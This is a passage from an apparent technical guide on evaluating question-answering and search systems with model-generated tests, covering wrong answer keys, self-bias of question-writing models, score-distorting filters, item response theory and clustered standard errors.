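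A developer can go too far in removing the words a question shares with its source passage. Even when PolQA's annotators searched freely, the passages they found contained over a third of the words in the questions. A test with almost no shared words would probably deflate the score of a keyword-based system, because real users know some of the right terms.

To check how much wording the questions share with the documents, the developer can run BM25 alone and count how often it ranks a correct chunk first. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) uses this figure to check that filtering and paraphrasing have removed copied wording. On QASPER, a set of human-written questions, BM25 ranked a correct chunk first for 22.7% of questions. No single value is right for every collection, and a low figure could also mean that the questions are unclear. Comparing generated questions with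 even a few real ones on the same documents is more informative. If BM25 succeeds on 60% of the generated questions and 25% of the real ones, borrowed wording is a likely cause.

The company could also write the question before choosing the passage, as Clark and colleagues did. It could describe a customer who is moving next Friday, have a model write that customer's message, and only then look for the page that answers it. The model may still bring in technical terms from its training, but it can't copy them from the help page. This takes more work because someone has to find each answer, and many questions won't have one. In the English part of TyDi QA, only half of the questions had an answer in the article that a Google search found for them.

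## Wrong answer keys and the advantage of the model that wrote the test

Suppose a model writes 100 questions about the broadband company's help pages, and ten of its answer keys are wrong. One wrong key concerns the reconnection fee, which the company waives for customers who renew for 12 months. In that key, the waiver applies to anyone who has already been a customer for 12 months. If the same model runs the chatbot, it may well misread the help page the same way, and the program will then mark its wrong answer correct.

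In the extreme case, the model repeats all ten mistakes and makes no others. The table compares it with a perfect system and with another system that is as accurate as the model, but whose errors fall on a random tenth of the questions and never match a wrong key.

| System | True accuracy | Score | Bias (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect system | 100% | 90% | −10 |
| Question-writing model | 90% | 100% | +10 |
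| Equally accurate rival | 90% | 81% | −9 |

The test puts the question-writing model above a perfect system and 19 points above its equal. For any system, the error from wrong keys is:

bias = w × (m − a)

Here w is the share of questions with a wrong key. Among those questions, m is the share on which the system gives the same wrong answer as the key, and a is the share on which it gives the correct answer. Wrong keys therefore deflate the score of a system that usually answers those questions correctly, and inflate the score of one that usually repeats the key's mistake. Multiple-choice questions raise m, because a system that picks one of three wrong options at random matches a wrong key a third of the time.

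### Why models match their own keys

A model can gain from writing the keys even if it doesn't always repeat its mistakes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, prove this for a group of T models. They treat each model as giving every possible answer with a certain probability, both when it writes a key and when it takes the test. If p_i(y) is the probability that model i gives answer y, the model matches its own key with a probability equal to the sum of p_i(y)² over all answers. Let E₁ be the average of this probability over the models, and E₂ the average over all pairings of a key writer with a test taker, including each model with itself. Then:

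E₁ − E₂ = (1 / 2T²) × sum over all pairs of models and all answers of (p_i(y) − p_j(y))²

A sum of squares can't be negative, so on average models match their own keys at least as often as they match keys from the whole group.

Suppose model A answers a question with "£25" 90% of the time and "free" 10% of the time, while model B says "£25" 40% of the time and "free" 60%. A matches its own key 82% of the time and B matches its own 52% of the time, which averages 67%. They match each other's keys only 42% of the time, so the average over all four pairings is 54.5%. The calculation uses only how often each model agrees with itself and with the other, so these figures are the same whichever answer is correct.

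The proof covers the average, not every model. For example, B would match 60% of the keys from a model that always says "free", which is more than it matches of its own. The proof also assumes that a model answers under the same conditions in which it wrote the keys. This is a fair assumption for a mathematics test, but less so for a test about documents, where the model has the source passage while writing but only search results while answering.

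### Measuring self-bias

A model's raw score on its own test doesn't reveal self-bias, because the test may simply be easy. Yuan and colleagues therefore use two formulas:

relative performance = model's score ÷ average score of a group of reference models

self-bias = relative performance on the model's own test − relative performance on a human-written test

If a model scores 72% on its own test and the reference models average 60%, its relative performance is 1.20. If it scores 44% on a human-written test where the reference models average 40%, its relative performance there is 1.10. Its self-bias is the difference, 0.10, which amounts to a 6-point advantage on a test with an average score of 60%.

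Simpler measures can mislead. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test of AI agents with tasks from several generators, compares each model's success rate on tasks written by its own model family with its rate on the rest. The average difference is 0.5 points, but two models did more than 25 points better on their own family's tasks and two others did more than 18 points worse. The comparison doesn't adjust for difficulty, so these gaps could mean that some families wrote easier tasks than others. The "Bias Index" in *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) compares a family's accuracy with that of other models on the same test. It has no second test as a baseline, so a weak family with a large advantage could still get an index near zero. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns of similar confusion between bias and real ability when models judge their own answers.

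Yuan and colleagues had seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding, and compared the results with results from two human-made tests, MATH and MMLU-Pro. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

The human tests served as the baseline, but there were signs that two of the seven models had seen the mathematics questions in training and that four had seen the language questions. Such exposure lowers the measured self-bias of those models and raises that of the others. It can't change the average, because the seven models also served as the reference group, and relative performances within a reference group always average 1.

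To find where the advantage came from, they changed one ingredient of the test at a time.

| Source of the advantage | Test used to measure it | Mathematics | Language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong keys | Human questions, model's keys | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
| Choice of subject | Model's questions, reworded and with new keys | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
| Writing style | Human questions reworded by the model, human keys | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |

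Wrong keys account for most of the advantage in both subjects. The percentages are shares of the sum of the three parts. In mathematics the parts add up to 0.137, more than the total advantage of 0.103, so the effects overlap and the shares are approximate. The figures for choice of subject also depend on OpenAI's o3-mini, used in place of human annotators.

By o3-mini's judgement, 87.7% of the models' mathematics keys were correct, with a range from 81.9% to 92.7%. Ten wrong keys in 100 is therefore realistic when a model writes questions and answers them from its own knowledge.

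### When the same model writes and judges

Some tests have no answer key, and a model judges the answers directly. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, 2025) studied this arrangement with translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language direction, translated all three models' texts, and graded the translations. The table gives each model's average rank over four directions, from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo into English. Lower is better, and ties were possible.

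| Model ranked | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on the test it wrote, but at most one of them can actually be the best. Xu and colleagues measure self-bias as the rank a model gives itself minus the average rank it gets from the other two, so a more negative number means a larger advantage. Claude's self-bias is 1.12 − 1.67, or −0.55. The other models' rankings only approximate true quality, because those models have biases too.

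They then isolated the writing role by scoring the translations with an independent automatic metric, and the judging role by using texts written by people.

| What the model did | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrote the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Judged the translations | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Judging seems to produce more bias than writing the test. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, but the evidence is mixed. Doing both produced more bias than writing alone for all three models, but it produced more than judging alone only for Claude. The rows are also based on different texts, so their values can't simply be added or subtracted.

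The advantage from writing the test seems to come mainly from repetitive text. In languages the models know poorly, each model reused its own stock phrases, and 22.3% of Gemini's texts got stuck repeating them. When Xu and colleagues kept only the 50 most varied texts from each model, this advantage shrank for all three.

These results are partly reassuring for tests in English. When the models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias was small, ranging from −0.15 to 0.14. In a second experiment, which used open-ended chat prompts, Gemini and Claude showed almost no self-bias in English, but GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 places too high, much the same as with prompts in Bemba.

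Another result is relevant to any test in which one model writes both the questions and the answer key. When Gemini had to supply a reference translation along with each Bemba text, its error score on those texts fell from 8.49 to 2.73, apparently because it wrote texts that it could translate well. The effect was much smaller for GPT-4.1 and Claude.

### Self-bias in tests written from documents

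Both Yuan and colleagues and Xu and colleagues had models write questions from task descriptions or topics rather than from a fixed set of documents, so the models could choose the content. In Yuan's tests, the models also had to work out the answers unaided.

In *RAGalyst*, Gao, Pham and colleagues (2025) ran the comparison with documents. They had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-30B each write 500 questions from the same army documents, then had all three models answer all 1,500. For each question, the answering model received the top ten chunks from the same search engine. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how closely it matched the key.

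| Answering model | GPT-4o-mini's questions | Gemini's questions | Qwen's questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.820 | 0.852 | 0.827 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.852 | 0.874 | 0.897 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.876 | 0.859 | 0.888 |

The models averaged 0.861 both on their own questions and on each other's. With the three models as their own reference group, the average self-bias by Yuan and colleagues' formula is also zero to two decimal places. Chance could hide an advantage of about a point, but a self-bias of 0.058, as in language understanding, would have meant an advantage of about five points here.

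Gao and colleagues also measured faithfulness, which is how well the retrieved text supports an answer. The models scored slightly higher on their own questions, averaging 0.897 against 0.878. In the paper's figures, Gemini and GPT-4o-mini each did best on their own set, although Gao and colleagues write that only Gemini did. Wrong keys can't explain this difference in faithfulness, because the measure doesn't involve the key.

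The experiment covers one subject and three fairly small models. It also had safeguards that many pipelines lack, such as discarding questions whose answers the passage did not support. It shows that self-bias can be negligible in a test written from documents, but not that it always is.

### How far a source text helps

A source text should reduce the number of wrong keys, because the model only has to find the answer, not work it out. The best evidence is *EpiQAL* (Wei, Min and colleagues, 2026), in which Qwen3-30B wrote multiple-choice questions from research articles on tropical diseases. Models from three other families then checked every option. For 2.2% to 3.6% of the questions, depending on the type, they rejected every option marked correct. That is well below the 12% of wrong keys in Yuan's mathematics tests, although the subjects and the checkers differ.

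Considerable faults remain. Across all options, right and wrong, the checkers rejected 4.4% to 9.8% and sent another 1.5% to 3.9% to a human reviewer. If an option meant to be wrong is actually correct, a system that chooses it unfairly loses the mark.

Simpler generators may do worse. Gao and colleagues used the generator from the Ragas library on the same material and had GPT-4o-mini check whether each passage contained the answer to its question. The answer was in the passage for 61.8% of the army questions, 47.3% of the bridge engineering questions and 30.6% of the cybersecurity questions. These figures are probably too low, because the same check passed only 62% of a set of questions that biomedical specialists wrote about research articles. Even so, a model evidently sometimes writes questions and keys that go beyond the passage in its prompt.

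A source text also changes who benefits from a faulty key. If a key omits the reconnection-fee waiver because the model was given only half the passage, the same model will lose marks when it later finds the whole passage and mentions the waiver. Missing text therefore deflates even the score of the model that wrote the key. That model gains an advantage only from mistakes it would repeat with better information, such as misreading "renew".

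Gao and colleagues saw a mild version of this mismatch. GPT-4o-mini wrote each key from a single chunk but later answered from ten, and GPT-5 judged its answers more detailed than the key in 58.4% of the army questions. The model's answers often differed from its own keys in length and detail, which may be one reason the comparison found so little self-bias. It also means much of the variation in those scores reflects how much detail an answer contains, so a small advantage from shared mistakes would be hard to see.

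The source also limits the choice of subject. If a program picks chunks at random, a model that is good at chemistry can't fill the test with chemistry questions. It can still choose which fact in the chunk to ask about, and the Bemba result suggests that some models tend to choose material they can handle. But this is a narrow choice, and choice of subject contributed little even in Yuan's tests, where the models had much more freedom.

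A source text does not change the part of the advantage that comes from style. That part was the smallest of the three in Yuan's tests, at least for the models that answer the questions. Search models can gain a separate advantage when a related model has written the queries.

### When the answer requires judgement

The model that wrote the test can have a large advantage even when the test is based on source documents and carefully checked. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write pairs of conversations about documents on machine learning, biomedicine and finance. One conversation in each pair contained a deliberate flaw, such as an evasive or badly organised answer. The models under test had to identify the worse conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw. A separate model checked that the documents supported everything in the conversations apart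 from the flaw.

GPT-5.5 wrote this test and came second among 21 models on it, while Claude Opus 4.7 came 11th. Tang and colleagues then had Opus 4.7 write a second test from the same documents, on which Opus 4.7 rose to third and GPT-5.5 fell to seventh. Both changes are in the direction that self-bias predicts, and the other 19 models kept nearly the same order (Kendall's tau of 0.91). The second test had only 107 usable pairs, compared with 652 in the first, so the exact ranks are uncertain.

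The task probably explains why the result differs so much from that of Gao and colleagues. A reader can check whether the army manual tells a team to return after meeting the enemy, but deciding whether an answer is "evasive" or merely "disorganised" is partly a matter of opinion. The model that planted the flaw is likely to make the same distinction when it takes the test.

Wei and colleagues' results are weakly consistent with this explanation. For each of their three question types, they had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write new questions from 50 articles, then compared how 13 models ranked on these questions and on the original ones, which Qwen3-30B had written. The rank correlation was 0.86 for looking up facts, 0.81 for combining several findings, and 0.74 for inferring a study's conclusions when its discussion section was hidden.

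Without the Qwen models, the last of these correlations rose to 1.00. Nearly every change in order on the conclusion questions must therefore have involved a Qwen model, as one would expect if Qwen models had an advantage on Qwen's questions. But Wei and colleagues don't report whether those models moved up or down, and 50 articles is a small sample. On the questions that combine findings, removing the Qwen models lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.76.

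Other tests that don't use documents have mixed results. For example, *RoleConflictBench* (2025), which asks models to weigh conflicting social duties, found no advantage for either of the two models that wrote its questions, even though the questions call for judgement. A developer therefore can't predict self-bias from the type of question alone. A test of a company's refund rules probably has little self-bias, but one that asks for the "best" advice to a customer could have much more, so it is worth having another model write a second version as a check.

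### Using several question-writing models

Yuan and colleagues propose a remedy in which several models write the test together. The models pool their lists of topics, and a randomly chosen model rewords each question. The model that originally wrote the question is then shown every model's answer and decides whether to revise the key.

The last step combines the tests by weight. The program starts with equal weights and calculates every model's score on the combined test. It then correlates these scores with the scores on each separate test, and gives more weight to tests that rank the models more like the combined test does. It repeats this until the weights stop changing, then draws questions from each test in proportion to its final weight.

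The table shows the effect of each stage in mathematics. The last column gives the correlation between models' scores on the generated test and on the human one.

| Test | Self-bias | Correlation with human test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each model's own test | 0.121 | 0.786 |
| With shared topics, rewording and revised keys | 0.100 | 0.837 |
| Combined with equal weights | 0.022 | 0.922 |
| Combined with calculated weights | 0.014 | 0.939 |

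Across three subjects and two ways of generating questions, the full procedure raised the average correlation from 0.655 to 0.833 and cut self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009. Most of the improvement came from combining the tests. Revising the keys improved their accuracy only from 87.7% to 89.2%, and with three question-writing models, the calculated weights barely reduced self-bias, from 0.031 with equal weights to 0.030. The weights could do harm if most of the models share a mistake, because the one test with correct keys would then look like the outlier.

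With equal weights, self-bias stayed at 0.021 as the number of questions per topic rose from 50 to 200, but it fell from 0.031 to 0.008 as the number of models writing the questions rose from three to seven.

The example from the start of this section shows why. Suppose five models each write 20 of the 100 questions, each gets two keys wrong, and each repeats only its own mistakes. A model with a true accuracy of 90% now scores 20 out of 20 on its own questions and about 65 out of 80 on the rest, or 85% overall. A perfect system still scores 90%, so the ranking is correct again. A model that is also 90% accurate but wrote none of the questions scores 81%, so it trails the model that wrote some by 4 points instead of 19.

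Combining tests therefore gives each model that wrote one a smaller advantage, but a model that wrote none is still at a disadvantage, and the wrong keys still lower the perfect system's score by 10 points. If a developer wants to compare four models for a chatbot, it is simpler to have a fifth model from a different family write the questions. Tang and colleagues' results support this, because changing which model wrote the questions hardly affected the ranking of the models that had written none.

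When every model good enough to write the questions is also a candidate, the developer can score each candidate without the questions it wrote. *DynamicMCPBench* leaves out all questions written by the candidate's model family. This hardly changed the order of the models, but GLM-5.1 fell from 50.3% to 46.4%, losing a clear second place and ending level with the third-placed model. Because each candidate then faces a slightly different test, the developer should check that the question sets are about equally difficult.

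The same rule can apply to judging. In *CoEval* (2026), no model judges answers from its own family. A correction for any remaining preference moved the scores by at most 0.016 and changed no rankings. A judge with a correct answer key also has less room for favouritism than the translation judges had.

None of these measures shows how many keys are wrong. To estimate that, someone has to compare a random sample of keys with the documents. If five of 100 sampled keys are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The developer can then look for the remaining wrong keys, starting with questions where the question-writing model's answer matches the key but all the other strong systems agree on a different answer. Those keys are probably wrong.

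## Filters that make the remaining questions easier or harder

Deleting questions with wrong answer keys is one kind of filter, a rule that removes some generated questions before anyone calculates a score. Developers use filters to get rid of faulty or trivial questions. But if a filter removes a larger share of the questions a system misses than of those it answers correctly, the system's score rises, whether or not the removed questions were faulty. For a system that scores a before filtering,

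score after filtering = a × c / (a × c + (1 − a) × w)

Let c be the share of correctly answered questions that the filter keeps, and w the share of missed questions that it keeps. Suppose the broadband chatbot answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a filter keeps 540 of those (c = 0.9) and 200 of the 400 that the chatbot missed (w = 0.5). The score rises from 60% to 73%. The higher score is more accurate if the missed questions that the filter removed made no sense or had wrong answer keys, but it is inflated if they were questions that customers really ask.

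### Keeping questions that a search can find

Round-trip filtering keeps a question only if a search returns its source passage. It is meant to remove questions that are too vague or don't fit their source. *Promptagator* (2022) first trains a search model on all the generated questions, then keeps only those for which the model returns the source among its top results. Saad-Falcon and colleagues use a stricter filter in ARES, which requires the source to rank first.

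Both projects use the filtered questions as training data, where losing some good but difficult ones does little harm. But when the questions are used as a test, the filter removes exactly the ones the search fails on.

In the extreme case, a developer filters the questions with the same search engine that the test measures. If the filter keeps only questions for which the engine ranks the source first, the engine scores 100% at Hit@1 regardless of its quality. Even an engine that returned the moving-house page for every query would score 100%, because the filter would keep only the few questions written from that page.

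Suppose the broadband company's engine ranks the source first for 600 of 1,000 questions, and 100 of the other 400 are too vague for anyone to answer. A fair score would leave out the vague questions, giving 600 out of 900, or 67%. The engine scores 60% without the filter and 100% with it, because the filter keeps only the 600 questions for which the engine ranked the source first. A rival engine that also ranks the source first for 600 questions, 450 of them the same, scores 75% on the filtered test. Filtering with the rival instead would swap the two scores.

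A looser filter inflates the score less. If an engine ranks the source in its top 20 for 80% of questions and in its top five for 60%, keeping only the questions with the source in the top 20 raises Hit@5 from 60% to 75%. Filtering with an engine that isn't part of the comparison also helps, but it still favours engines that work like the filter. A BM25 filter, for example, will tend to keep questions that share rare words with their sources.

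### Checking that the source supports the answer

Other filters have a model reread the source. In *Reinforced Information Retrieval* (2025), which generates training data, the model receives the document and question again and rejects questions that aren't relevant to the document. Shen and colleagues discard any question that fails even one item on a checklist. For questions that combine several passages, one item is whether every step is logically necessary. *LLMs to Support a Domain Specific Knowledge Assistant* (2025) describes an older form of round-trip filtering, in which a model answers the question again and the program compares the new answer with the original.

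These checks usually make a score more accurate, because unanswerable questions with an answer key lower every system's score. But they inflate the score when the checking model rejects sound questions that are difficult for it. A customer might ask, "What will reconnection cost me if I sign up for another year?" The passage supports the answer "nothing", but the reader has to connect "another year" with "12 months" and "waive" with a price of zero. A weak model may label the question unanswerable. Checks do reject sound questions in this way. The one that Gao and colleagues used rejected 38% of the questions that biomedical specialists had written.

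Having a model answer each question twice removes questions it answers inconsistently, but a wrong key passes if the model makes the same mistake both times. If that model then takes the test with the source passage supplied, it will score close to 100% because the filter kept the questions it answers consistently, much as a search engine does well on questions it has filtered.

### Removing questions that a model can answer from memory

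To reduce knowledge leakage, a developer can ask a model every question without giving it the documents, then delete the questions it answers correctly. The share removed depends on the subject. *BIRCO* (2024), a test of search with complicated queries, used GPT-4 as the filter and removed 56% of the queries in a task about identifying novels, 7% in a task about finding clinical trials, and none in two other tasks.

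This filter tends to deflate the score, because customers also ask questions the model can answer from memory. In the earlier example where memory raised a chatbot's score from 72% to 82%, the filter would bring the score back to about 72%, which is a better measure of what the search contributes.

The rule also has to account for lucky guesses. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time, so a rule based on a single attempt would delete about a quarter of the questions the model knows nothing about. *HeurekaBench* (2026), whose questions are generated from scientific findings, deletes a multiple-choice question only if both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 answer it correctly. Two models guessing independently would both be right about 6% of the time. For *MMCR* (2025), a test about scientific papers, people read the models' reasoning before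 deleting any questions.

A filter based on one model may do little to remove questions whose answers another model knows. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested this on 11,990 multiple-choice questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the four options, not the question, and made eight attempts at each one with the options in random order. The filter removed questions that Haiku got right at least five times.

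On the 8,128 questions that remained, Haiku scored 20.4% and GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% without seeing the question. Haiku's score is below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because the filter kept questions whose options misled it. Humans wrote these questions, and Ovcharov found no such problem on another legal exam, whose options were only pointers such as "i and iii". But where the problem exists, if a developer filters with a cheap model and then compares it with a stronger one, the stronger model can still often answer from the options alone, while the cheap model no longer can.

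### Removing copied wording

A filter can also delete questions that share too much wording with their source. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* applies one to questions that a Gemma 4 model wrote about 200 Wikipedia articles. The program rejects a question if it shares any run of four words with the source text, or if its ROUGE-L score against that text is above 0.35. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed:

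ROUGE-L = 2 × words in the shared sequence / (words in the question + words in the source text)

A second call to the model then paraphrases each remaining question, and the paraphrase must pass the same filter. Of 2,306 questions, 1,945 were left, and the researchers selected 951 to balance four question types.

After filtering, BM25 ranked a correct chunk first for 36.3% of the questions, compared with 22.7% for the human-written questions in QASPER. The paper treats the low 36.3% figure as proof that the filter worked. The filter may have worked, but there is no figure for the unfiltered questions, so the size of the effect is unknown. The comparison with QASPER also doesn't show how much copied wording remains, because QASPER has 1,585 papers and BM25 has to rank a correct chunk above many more wrong ones.

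The filter also allows a lot of overlap that helps retrieval. "How much is the reconnection fee?" has six words, and the broadband sentence about reconnection has 14. The longest shared sequence is two words, such as "the fee", so the score is 4/20, or 0.20, and the question passes. Yet it contains "reconnection", which is rare enough for BM25 to rank the passage near the top. The ROUGE-L score doesn't reflect this because it weights every word equally, whereas BM25 gives most weight to rare words.

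Long source texts weaken the ROUGE-L rule further. A ten-word question can't score above 0.35 against a text of 48 words or more, even if all its words appear in that text in the same order. One of the four question types was about whole sections of an article, so probably only the four-word rule mattered for those questions.

Filtering out questions that share many words with their source document lowers scores, most of all for keyword search. This corrects an inflated score if users would choose other words, but makes the score too low if they would use the document's terms. Ma and colleagues selected queries by whether a person would know the concepts in them. This is a more direct way to match users' wording, but it requires human queries to compare against.

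### Keeping questions that a strong model misses

Many developers want a test that current models can't pass. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote the questions, and the organisers rejected any that leading models answered correctly. Developers apply the same idea to generated questions. *MiroEval* (2026), a test of AI research agents, took 96 generated queries that seemed to need outside sources and kept the 50 for which a baseline answer was inadequate.

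*ARCH-B* (2026) generated 2,200 questions, tested four models on them, and kept the 1,013 that at most two models answered correctly, before a manual review. The published counts imply that the models averaged 36% on the kept questions. At least three models answered each discarded question correctly, so the average on the full set must have been between 57% and 71%. The filter alone therefore lowered the average by at least 20 points.

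The drop is usually larger for the model that did the filtering, which affects the choice between models more than a uniform drop would. Suppose models A and B each answer 70% of customers' questions correctly every time and have a one-third chance of answering each of the other 30% correctly, so both are 80% accurate. The company runs A once and keeps only the questions A missed. These all come from A's uncertain 30%, so A has a one-third chance of answering each correctly on a second run. B's score depends on how many of them are also uncertain for B.

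| Model and run | All questions | Questions A missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, on the run used for filtering | 80% | 0% |
| A, on a second run | 80% | 33% |
| B, if its uncertain questions are unrelated to A's | 80% | 80% |
| B, if half of A's uncertain questions are uncertain for B too | 80% | 67% |
| B, if its uncertain questions are the same as A's | 80% | 33% |

If models A and B have unrelated weaknesses, the filtered test puts B 47 points ahead of A even though they are equally good. A company that already uses A could then pay to switch to B with no benefit to its customers. If the two models have identical weaknesses, the test ranks them correctly but makes both look much worse than they are.

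Keeping only the questions that a model misses raises the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and the model misses all of those and 20% of the others. The filter keeps 240 questions, and the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%. Expert review doesn't always catch these errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* had incorrect or unphysical reference answers.

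### Is the filtered test fair to the models that filtered it?

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested a filter called AFLite with 18 language models and four existing question sets. Two sets test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and two test common sense. AFLite uses one model to turn each question into a list of numbers, then trains many simple classifiers on those numbers. It deletes the questions that most classifiers get right and repeats this until few such questions remain.

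Filtering with stronger models generally made the test harder for every model. On one set, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after a strong model had filtered it. Guessing would score about 33%. The models' ranking also depended on which model did the filtering. When the filter and the tested model came from the same pretrained model, the tested model almost always fell several places and never rose.

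Some of the reordering may be noise because, as Phang and colleagues point out, a few questions can move a model several places in the ranking when all scores are close to chance. In the two sets where several people had labelled each question, the filter also favoured questions they disagreed on, so the comparison depended more on ambiguous or mislabelled questions.

The latest follow-up is from November 2026. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, examines filters in which a panel of models votes and the test keeps questions that few of them answer. Li proves that a model can't gain from its own vote, provided the answers that voted are also the answers scored. Suppose an outside model takes the panel member's seat. The decision changes only for questions where the rest of the panel is exactly at the threshold and the two models differ. With the member on the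 panel, the test keeps such questions if the member misses them and drops them if it answers them correctly. The member's loss is:

loss = (e × s + d × (1 − s)) / n

Here s is the member's score on the test filtered with the outsider, e is the number of questions kept only because the member voted, d is the number dropped only because it voted, and n is the size of the test filtered with the member. No term can be negative. If s is 40%, e and d are both 10, and n is 200, the member's score falls 5 points to 35%.

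Li measured typical losses by applying published filtering rules, with randomly chosen panels, to stored results from two existing tests. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, a panel member lost 4.1 points when the panel had eight models and 0.4 when it had 96. On MMLU, a member lost 6.5 points in a panel of eight and 1.0 in a panel of 64.

Running the model again removes only part of the effect. When panel members voted using their answers to one BigCodeBench prompt format and were scored on another, they still lost about a third as much. Models that hadn't voted also scored about 0.7 points lower when four of the eight panel members came from their model line than when the panel was more varied.

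Li also looked at MMLU-Pro, whose developers removed MMLU questions that more than half of eight models had answered correctly. On the remaining MMLU questions, five of those eight models scored 1.7 points lower than expected for systems of similar overall accuracy. When Li included 79 systems derived from the filtering models, 36 pairs of systems clearly changed order. In every pair, the system that fell behind was derived from the Llama 2 models, which made up four of the eight filtering models.

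But the order of capable models hardly changed. Among 35 systems that scored at least 30% on the remaining questions, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, no more than in random subsets of the same size. People had also reviewed MMLU-Pro's questions after the filtering, and Li couldn't separate their decisions from the panel's. A large, varied panel therefore seems much less harmful than a single filtering model, but a developer should still say which models voted. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, doesn't name its screening models and acknowledges that their effect on the rankings is unknown.

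### Measuring difficulty without deleting questions

Instead of deleting easy questions, a developer can keep them all and estimate how difficult each one is. Carmel and colleagues did this for the 895 LiveRAG questions, using the answers of the competing systems. Their method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. It gives each system a skill θ and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which describes how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones:

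chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Consider a question with difficulty 0 and two systems with skills of 1 and −1. If the discrimination is 2, their chances are 88% and 12%. If it is 0.5, they are 62% and 38%, and the question says much less about which system is better. The program starts with none of these values and searches for the set that best fits all the observed scores. (LiveRAG's correctness scores allow partial credit, so the researchers adapted the method.)

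The competition had two sessions with different teams. Each session had 500 questions, and 105 appeared in both. A question's average score depends partly on which teams faced it, and item response theory adjusts for this by putting all the questions on one scale. The adjustment made little difference here, since estimated difficulty had a correlation of −0.97 with the average score.

Needing two documents was the clearest source of difficulty. The 137 questions written from two documents had an average difficulty of 0.09, compared with −1.08 for the 758 written from one. If the discrimination were 1 for both kinds, a system with a 50% chance of correctly answering an average single-document question would have about a 24% chance on an average two-document question.

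Search-style keywords, severe spelling mistakes and wording unlike the document's also tended to make questions harder. Questions written in an expert's style were slightly easier than those in a novice's, probably because they contained terms that helped the search. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, but they suggest that a filter that keeps easy questions could remove many that resemble what real users type.

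Harder questions also tended to discriminate less between systems (the correlation between difficulty and discrimination was −0.42), so keeping only the hardest questions may make a test worse at telling systems apart. Choosing questions that discriminate well has limits too. Li describes a reanalysis of SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, using only the tasks that some but not all of the top 20 systems had solved. The scores spread out and three neighbouring pairs swapped places, but the differences between neighbours were still too small to be reliable.

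All the competing systems used the same language model, Falcon3-10B, so a question may be rated difficult because of a gap in that model's knowledge. This is less of a concern because GPT-4.1 and several Llama models, answering without search, also did worse on the harder questions. A wrong answer key can also make a question look difficult, and the difficulty estimate alone can't distinguish such a question from one that is actually hard.

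### Scoring the questions that a filter removed

Users of a test can calculate how much the removed questions would have to differ from the kept ones to change a ranking. If a filter removed a share W of the questions and one system leads by D points on the rest, Li shows that the order on the full set reverses only if that system's lead is more than D/W points smaller on the removed questions than on the kept ones. With 40% removed and a lead of 4 points, the difference would have to exceed 10 points, so the other system would have to lead by more than 6 points on the removed questions.

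The developer who generated the questions still has the removed ones and can test the chatbot on them. Suppose the broadband company's filter kept 600 of 1,000 questions, and the chatbot answers 540 of those correctly, or 90%. Someone reads a random 50 of the 400 removed questions and judges 20 of them faulty. The chatbot answers 9 of the other 30 correctly. At those rates, about 240 of the removed questions are sound, and the chatbot would answer about 72 of them correctly. Its estimated score on all the sound questions is 612 out of 840, or 73%.

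## Few documents and few questions per document

A chatbot's answers to questions about the same document tend to be right or wrong together, so a score on, say, 500 filtered questions can be much less precise than it would be if the questions were independent. Suppose the broadband company's search index is missing the moving-house page. The chatbot then fails all five questions about that page, and the last four failures add little to what the first one showed. Five questions about different pages would have tested whether the search could find each of those pages.

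Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several households in one village. Yansaneh, in *Overview of sample design issues for household surveys*, a chapter of a United Nations handbook, gives the usual measure of the lost precision. With m questions per document and an intra-document correlation of r, the variance of the score (its standard error squared) grows by a factor called the design effect:

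design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Suppose a test has 20 documents and five questions on each, the design that van Elburg and colleagues used, and that the system answers 80% correctly and r is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 100 questions give about as much information as 45 independent ones. The standard error is 5.9 points, compared with 4.0 for 100 documents with one question each, and the 95% interval is 68–92% instead of 72–88%.

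Writing more questions about the same 20 documents helps little. Ten questions per document would lower the standard error only to 5.4 points, and no number of questions could bring it below 4.9.

### Calculating the error from the results

A developer who doesn't know r can calculate the standard error directly from the results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences:

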